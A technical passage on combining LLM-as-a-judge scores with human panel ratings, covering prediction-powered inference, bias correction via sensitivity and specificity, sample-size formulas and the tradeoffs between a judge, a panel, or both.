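Human ratings can correct an automated judge's bias even when nobody knows its cause. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a developer adds instructions that make a chatbot's writing plainer and shorter, which improves it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer responses higher scores, and its scores show no improvement. After the developer rates 15 responses per version, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This draw was typical, as the corrected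 estimate averaged 1.46 points over 60 random draws. The correction changed the conclusion about 63 percent of the time.

The prompts for human rating have to be a random sample, because the judge's errors may not be typical on responses chosen for looking interesting. The developer also has to finish adjusting the judge's instructions before collecting these ratings. Otherwise the judge will fit the rated sample unusually well, and the correction will be too small. The correction treats the panel's ratings as correct, so if assessors mistake length for warmth, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake.

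Kim treats the problem as a two-stage survey. The judge first scores every response, and then assessors rate some of them. Each response has a known probability $\pi$ of being rated by an assessor, and the correction from each rated response is weighted by $1/\pi$. Assessors can therefore rate personal advice more often than recipes without biasing the overall average. Because the developer sets these probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

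This design also leads to a formula for planning a study. If a developer would need $n^*$ human ratings without a judge, and the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is $\rho^2$, the number needed when the judge scores $N$ responses in total is

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

For $n^* = 200$ and $\rho^2 = 0.7$, the developer needs 65 human ratings if the judge scores 2,000 responses, or 93 if it scores 400. The developer needs at least 60 however many responses the judge scores. Overestimating $\rho^2$ leaves the developer with too few ratings. If the true value is 0.4, those 65 ratings are equivalent to only about 106, not 200.

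Concentrating human ratings on the types of prompt where the judge is weakest only modestly reduces the number needed. In Kim's calculations, the reduction was up to 12.9 percent when $\rho^2$ was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2 percent when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

For yes-or-no attributes, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, then work backward from the share $\hat{p}$ that the judge reported:

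$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the earlier example, the judge reported apologies in 42 percent of refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The formula gives 0.12/0.6, or 20 percent, which is the correct rate. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues derive also allows for uncertainty in the two error rates.

This method still works when the share of apologies in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the new responses, a difference that would bias prediction-powered inference. But the judge's error rates have to be the same in both sets, and tuning may change them. In the example, the figure for the later version was 50 percent because the judge's specificity had fallen to 0.6. Correcting this figure with the old specificity of 0.7 gives 33 percent, although the true share is still 20, and so increases the false shift from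 8 points to 13. Each version therefore needs its own human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that lets the judge's performance vary across kinds of output.

The method of Lee and colleagues can also give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the judge to improve precision, even when the true share is 50 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

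### How many human ratings a judge is worth

Prediction-powered inference can also do worse than human ratings alone if the judge is poor, because subtracting a nearly random score adds noise. The solution is to give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\delta}_\lambda = \bar{H}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n\right)$$

The bars are averages, and the subscripts show which set of prompts each one covers. When $\lambda$ is 1, this is the estimator above, and when it is 0, the judge has no influence. If $N$ is very large, the variance is

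$$\frac{\sigma_H^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_J + \lambda^2\sigma_J^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_H/\sigma_J$, where it equals $\sigma_H^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. The $n$ human ratings are then as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings without a judge. With a squared correlation of 0.4, 60 human ratings are worth up to 100. If the 60 come from a total of only 300 responses, they are worth 88, because the judge's own average is then less precise.

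The gains in Arawjo's simulations came fairly close to the theoretical limit. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the average gain was 1.57 times, compared with a limit of 1.67, and the lowest was 1.36. The corrected tests also kept false positives near 5 percent. Arawjo recommends leaving the judge out when the squared correlation is below about 0.2, because the gain may be only a few percent. A study also needs at least 15 human ratings per version, and preferably 30.

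The correlation between the judge and the panel has to be calculated for the quantity the developer is estimating, which is usually a difference when comparing two versions of a model. Suppose a response's warmth depends mostly on the prompt (a variance of 4) and partly on the individual response (a variance of 1), and that the judge and the panel each add noise with a variance of 1. Across all responses, the squared correlation is 0.69, which suggests a gain of 3.3 times. But subtracting one version's rating from the other's for the same prompt removes the prompt's contribution, so the squared correlation of the differences is only 0.25 and the gain is 1.33 times. The higher correlation came largely from differences between prompts, such as replies about bereavement being warmer than replies about spreadsheets.

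Noise in the human ratings also limits the gain. If a single assessor's rating has a reliability of 0.3, its squared correlation with even a perfect judge can't exceed 0.3. A judge also can't reduce disagreement between assessors about which version is warmer. In the earlier example, with ten assessors each rating 10 responses per version, the standard error was 0.31 points. If a judge removed 40 percent of the variance from individual responses, the standard error would fall only to 0.28, because the judge wouldn't reduce the error that comes from having just ten assessors.

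Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit for yes-or-no scores. It applies to any unbiased way of combining a judge's scores with a random sample of human labels. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than people score the tested model's answers "yes", the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human labels can't exceed 0.5. Adding the judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The judge agrees with people 90 percent of the time, but half its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the judge increases the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.8.

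Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that outperform their judges, but their limit on how much a judge can add to human labels also applies to rare attributes, because the mathematics stays the same if "yes" and "no" trade places. If 4 percent of refusals contain an apology, a judge has to agree with people more than 96 percent of the time to more than double the effective number of human labels. For an attribute present in half of all responses, a judge that agrees 90 percent of the time, with equal error rates both ways, could make each human label count as much as 2.8. In their experiments with yes-or-no scores, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one.

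### Judge, panel or both

The best design depends on the kind of shift. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 responses per version with a differential bias of 0.1 standard deviations, and a panel rates 60 responses per version. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the panel's ratings is 0.4, combining them gives as precise an estimate as about 100 panel ratings per version alone. The power figures assume independent human ratings and a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-positive risk.

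| Shift | Judge alone | Panel alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 standard deviations) | Finds it, and gets the size roughly right | 99 percent power | Almost 100 percent power |
| Small (0.2 standard deviations) | Usually significant, but so is a false shift | 20 percent power | 29 percent power |
| Rare (2 percent of responses) | Flags most cases, along with many false alarms | 70 percent chance of reading at least one case | The panel checks what the judge flags |
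| One nobody has named | Misses it or scores it as something else | A tetrad test can detect it if it is large enough | The panel names it and the judge measures it |

The panel alone is enough to detect a large shift, and so is the judge if the developer knows its bias is small. Combining them mainly helps estimate the size of the shift more precisely.

A small shift is harder for both the judge and the panel to detect. If the judge's scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations, the true increase could be 0.2 with a bias of −0.1, or zero with a bias of +0.1. The panel doesn't have this problem, but it needs about 390 ratings per version for 80 percent power. Adding the judge reduces that to about 240, which is still a lot of reading for the panel.

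The correction can also increase the error. With a bias of 0.1, the uncorrected judge's typical error is about 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the corrected estimate and 0.18 for the panel alone. A developer who knew the bias was no larger than this would do better not to correct the judge's estimate, but they would need human ratings to tell a bias of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

Combining a judge with a panel is most useful when the shift is rare. Suppose only the later version encourages a risky decision, and does so in 2 percent of its responses. A judge that catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of other responses will flag 134 of the later version's 2,000 responses, 36 of them correctly, and about 100 of the earlier version's. The increase from 100 to 134 might be statistically significant, but a slight rise in the judge's false-alarm rate could also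 produce it. Sixty of the later version's responses chosen at random would contain about one real case, while 60 of its flagged responses would contain about 16, enough for the panel to see what has changed.

The panel should also read some unflagged responses, because the judge may have missed cases. The developer can then estimate how common the behavior is by weighting the flagged and unflagged groups as in Kim's design. If assessors read 50 of the 1,866 unflagged responses, each one represents about 37. A single case among those 50 would nearly double the estimate, so the result may be imprecise.

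A tetrad panel can detect a shift without anyone naming the quality that changed, but it needs about 61 trials even for a d-prime of 1. Prediction-powered inference can't reduce that number until there is an attribute for the judge to score. A language model could sort the responses in a tetrad test itself, but it might use cues that no reader would notice, so its score wouldn't show whether people can tell the versions apart. Tools such as VibeCheck can suggest what changed, and so can the panel's comments.
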